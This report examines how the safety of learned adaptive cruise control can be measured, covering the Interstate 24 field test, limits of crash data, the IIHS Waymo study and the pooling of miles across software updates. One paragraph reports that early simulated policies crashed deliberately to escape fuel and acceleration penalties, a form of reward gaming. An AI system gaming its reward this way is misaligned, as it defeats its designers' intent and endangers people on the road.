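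The main safeguard was the low speed, which let a trained driver take over quickly after an unexpected command. Puccetti also limited how much each update could change the learned values. These are sensible precautions for a supervised test, but neither is a constraint on collisions. Puccetti measured how fast the gain settled and how well the car followed its target speed.

Some problems appeared only outside the simulation study. Puccetti occasionally saw the gain diverge when the discount factor was 0.95 or higher. With one type of random exploration, the model-free algorithm did not settle at all during the test.

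The result most relevant to continual learning is that both gains rose to about 0.7 on a track with tight turns and slopes of up to 16%. The model-based algorithm stores only the last 5,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, so a car that moved from the level road to the hills would probably soon lose the gain that suited the level road. Puccetti did not test a return to the level road, but suggests storing separate gains for different speeds. The same approach could work for different kinds of road.

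*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later test that also measured accuracy, in which a real car kept pace with a virtual one at speeds of up to about 40 km/h. The average error along the road was 6.8 cm, and the largest was 50 cm, at the start. Errors this small hardly matter at normal following distances, but they measure only how well the car carried out a planned movement, not whether the plan would have been safe behind a real lead vehicle.

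### The 100-car test on Interstate 24

The largest of these tests took place near Nashville in November 2022. Up to 100 Nissan Rogues drove in morning traffic with a learned controller meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*).

The learned policy changed two settings of the factory ACC, the maximum speed and the time gap, which could be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. It did not operate the throttle or brakes, or receive the distance to the car ahead. The factory ACC measured that distance and kept the gap, and the researchers relied on its built-in safety functions to protect the people in the car. A drive without a crash is therefore evidence about the policy and the factory ACC together, much as it would be for a policy behind a safety filter.

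Earlier versions of the policy controlled acceleration directly, and the first two crashed in simulation. The first version's reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration, and Jang and colleagues report that the simulated cars crashed to avoid these penalties. This probably happened because a crash ended the episode. The second version received a point for every step and a penalty for gaps that were too short or too long, but still crashed. The crashes stopped in the third version, after the researchers included the fuel use of the cars behind and made training look further ahead. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one stopped the crashes.

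The road tests then exposed faults in the software around the policy. On Monday, when only five cars were trying the learned controller, the speed setting jumped to 59 mph while a car was at a standstill. The next day's version had new limits. In their final form, these kept the setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, except that it could never go below 20 mph or above 73 mph, so the highest possible setting at a standstill was 20 mph.

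The controller was supposed to work only westbound, but on Wednesday the software classified some eastbound driving as westbound. The team had fixed this by Thursday, when a slow server disrupted the target speeds. They fixed the server problem for Friday. These repairs changed only the software around the policy and left its weights the same, so they could not cause catastrophic forgetting, though they could have introduced new faults.

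The main analysis combines data from Wednesday to Friday. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had less varied speeds and used less fuel on average than vehicles farther back. Jang and colleagues compared vehicles by distance because nobody can know how traffic would have moved that week without the controlled cars. They call the findings preliminary because further analysis of the very large dataset could change them. Combining the three days may be reasonable for fuel use, since every car contributes to it all the time, but it would be riskier for collisions, because a fault on one day could account for most of the danger.

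The test was also far too short to measure a collision rate. Roadside cameras recorded about 13 million data points from the project's cars that week. If those points were as far apart as the average for all traffic, they covered roughly 5,700 miles. Even if none crashed over that distance, the rule of three would only show that the rate was probably below one crash per 1,900 miles.

Other road experiments have had similar aims. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) briefly surveys field tests of reinforcement learning in transport, some of them with scaled-down vehicles. It mentions travel time, energy use and traffic flow as outcomes, but not collision rates.

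### Crash data on production ACC

Cars with ordinary ACC drive enough miles for researchers to measure collision rates in principle. To calculate a rate, researchers need both a crash count and the distance people drove with the system on.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, which controls both steering and speed. ACC used by itself is Level 1, so these reports would not give a complete count of ACC crashes.

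Companies do not have to report their mileage either, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute counted 89 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles that a person would typically report to the police, and 50 involving vehicles from Cruise, another self-driving company. Cruise may have driven much less, so its lower count does not show that it was safer.

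Crash data also omit many of the controller's mistakes because drivers correct them. Suppose an ACC system fails to brake in time once every 10,000 miles, and the driver steps in successfully 99 times out of 100. The car then crashes once per million miles, although the system fails 100 times as often. That crash rate is a fair measure of the car and driver together, but it would greatly understate the risk of using the controller without an attentive driver.

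Drivers' attention can also change. IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. If ACC has a similar effect, a more reliable controller could make drivers slower to react to its remaining failures. Counting interventions would help, but drivers also brake when the system would have avoided a crash on its own, so not every intervention prevents a crash.

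Crash rates with and without ACC are also hard to compare because people tend to use ACC on easier roads. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, with or without ACC. If 90% of the miles with ACC are on motorways, the rate with ACC is 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of the other miles are on motorways, the rate without ACC is 3.1. ACC would seem to prevent 58% of crashes even though it prevented none. Comparing the same types of road would remove this error, although weather, traffic and drivers could still differ.

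An advantage of insurance claims is that insurers know how many cars they cover. But an insurer usually knows only whether a car has ACC, not whether it was on. If drivers use ACC for 20% of their miles and it prevents half of the crashes in those miles, total crashes fall by about 10%, or less if those miles were safer to begin with. Manufacturers also often sell ACC together with automatic emergency braking, so a fall in claims may be due to the emergency braking.

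### The 2026 Waymo study

The IIHS study shows how much work a fair comparison takes. Its results do not measure the safety of ACC, because the study covers Waymo's driverless taxis, which also steer, choose routes and handle junctions.

The researchers used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes away from public roads, crashes with the automation switched off and incidents that were not crashes. This left 736 crashes involving several companies. They then judged from the damage and injuries which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22%.

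This step was necessary because the human crash rate came from police reports, and people don't report about half of all crashes to the police. Self-driving companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025.

After this selection, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

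Including the less serious crashes could have reversed the result. In the whole sample, 22% of crashes were serious enough to keep. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the full count would have been almost 300, or about six per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of police-reported crashes.

The selection depends on the researchers' judgement, but moderate errors would not change the conclusion. Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had missed two-thirds of its police-reportable crashes. Chance matters less, since with 64 crashes a 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate.

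The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that sample was small. An average over all four cities may therefore poorly predict the result in a new city.

Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports a 91% reduction in rear-end collisions from the same study. This is the result closest to ACC's task, but it does not carry over to ACC because a driverless car can change lanes to avoid a stopped vehicle and has many more sensors than a typical ACC system. A comparable ACC study would need the miles driven with the system on and the crash rate of people driving similar cars without it on the same roads.

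### The distance needed to show a low rate

By the rule of three, the crash-free distance needed to support a target rate with 95% confidence is three divided by that rate.

| Target | Crash-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 4.06 crashes per million miles (human drivers in the IIHS study) | 0.74 million miles |
| 1.28 crashes per million miles (Waymo in the same study) | 2.3 million miles |
| 1 crash per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |

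The last distance is more than the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had recorded by June 2026. A single crash during the test raises each distance by more than half. Even a controller that crashes half as often as people has only a 22% chance of completing the first distance without a crash.

The human rate in the table includes every kind of police-reportable crash. For ACC, a fairer target would be the rate at which people run into the vehicle ahead on the same roads. That rate is lower, so test vehicles must drive farther to show that ACC meets it.

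### Pooling miles before and after an update

These calculations assume a constant crash rate, which a software update can change. Suppose one version of an ACC system drives 2 million miles without a crash, and an updated version then drives 200,000 miles without one. Pooling all the miles gives an upper limit of 1.4 crashes per million miles. But the new version's miles alone give an upper limit of 15 per million, nearly four times the human rate in the Waymo study.

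Pooling can also hide a regression. If the old version had nine crashes in 9 million miles and the new one has four in its first million, the rate has risen from 1.0 to 4.0 per million miles, but the combined rate is only 1.3.

Restarting the count after every update avoids this mistake, but a company that updates its software every few months may never collect enough miles with one version. Engineers could reasonably keep the old miles if an update changes only the display, but they have less reason to do so after retraining.

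A before-and-after comparison can also mislead because traffic and weather change over time. If an update arrives in November, winter roads could make it look dangerous. A manufacturer could avoid this by giving the update to a random half of its cars first and comparing both halves over the same weeks.

Even then, crashes are a slow way to detect a change. Take the system that fails once every 10,000 miles and crashes once every million. If an update doubled both rates, engineers would need about 23 million miles with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase in crashes. If they could reliably identify the failures in which the driver stepped in, they would need only about 230,000 miles with each version for the same chance of detecting the increase in failures. They could also record those situations and run both versions through them in a simulator.

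It is unclear whether any manufacturer publishes before-and-after results for ACC updates that respond to discovered failures. The institute's summary of the Waymo study does not separate crashes by software version, and Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles covers years of driving, presumably with many versions. To judge an update, outside researchers would need the miles, crashes and driver interventions for each version, and the date each car received it.
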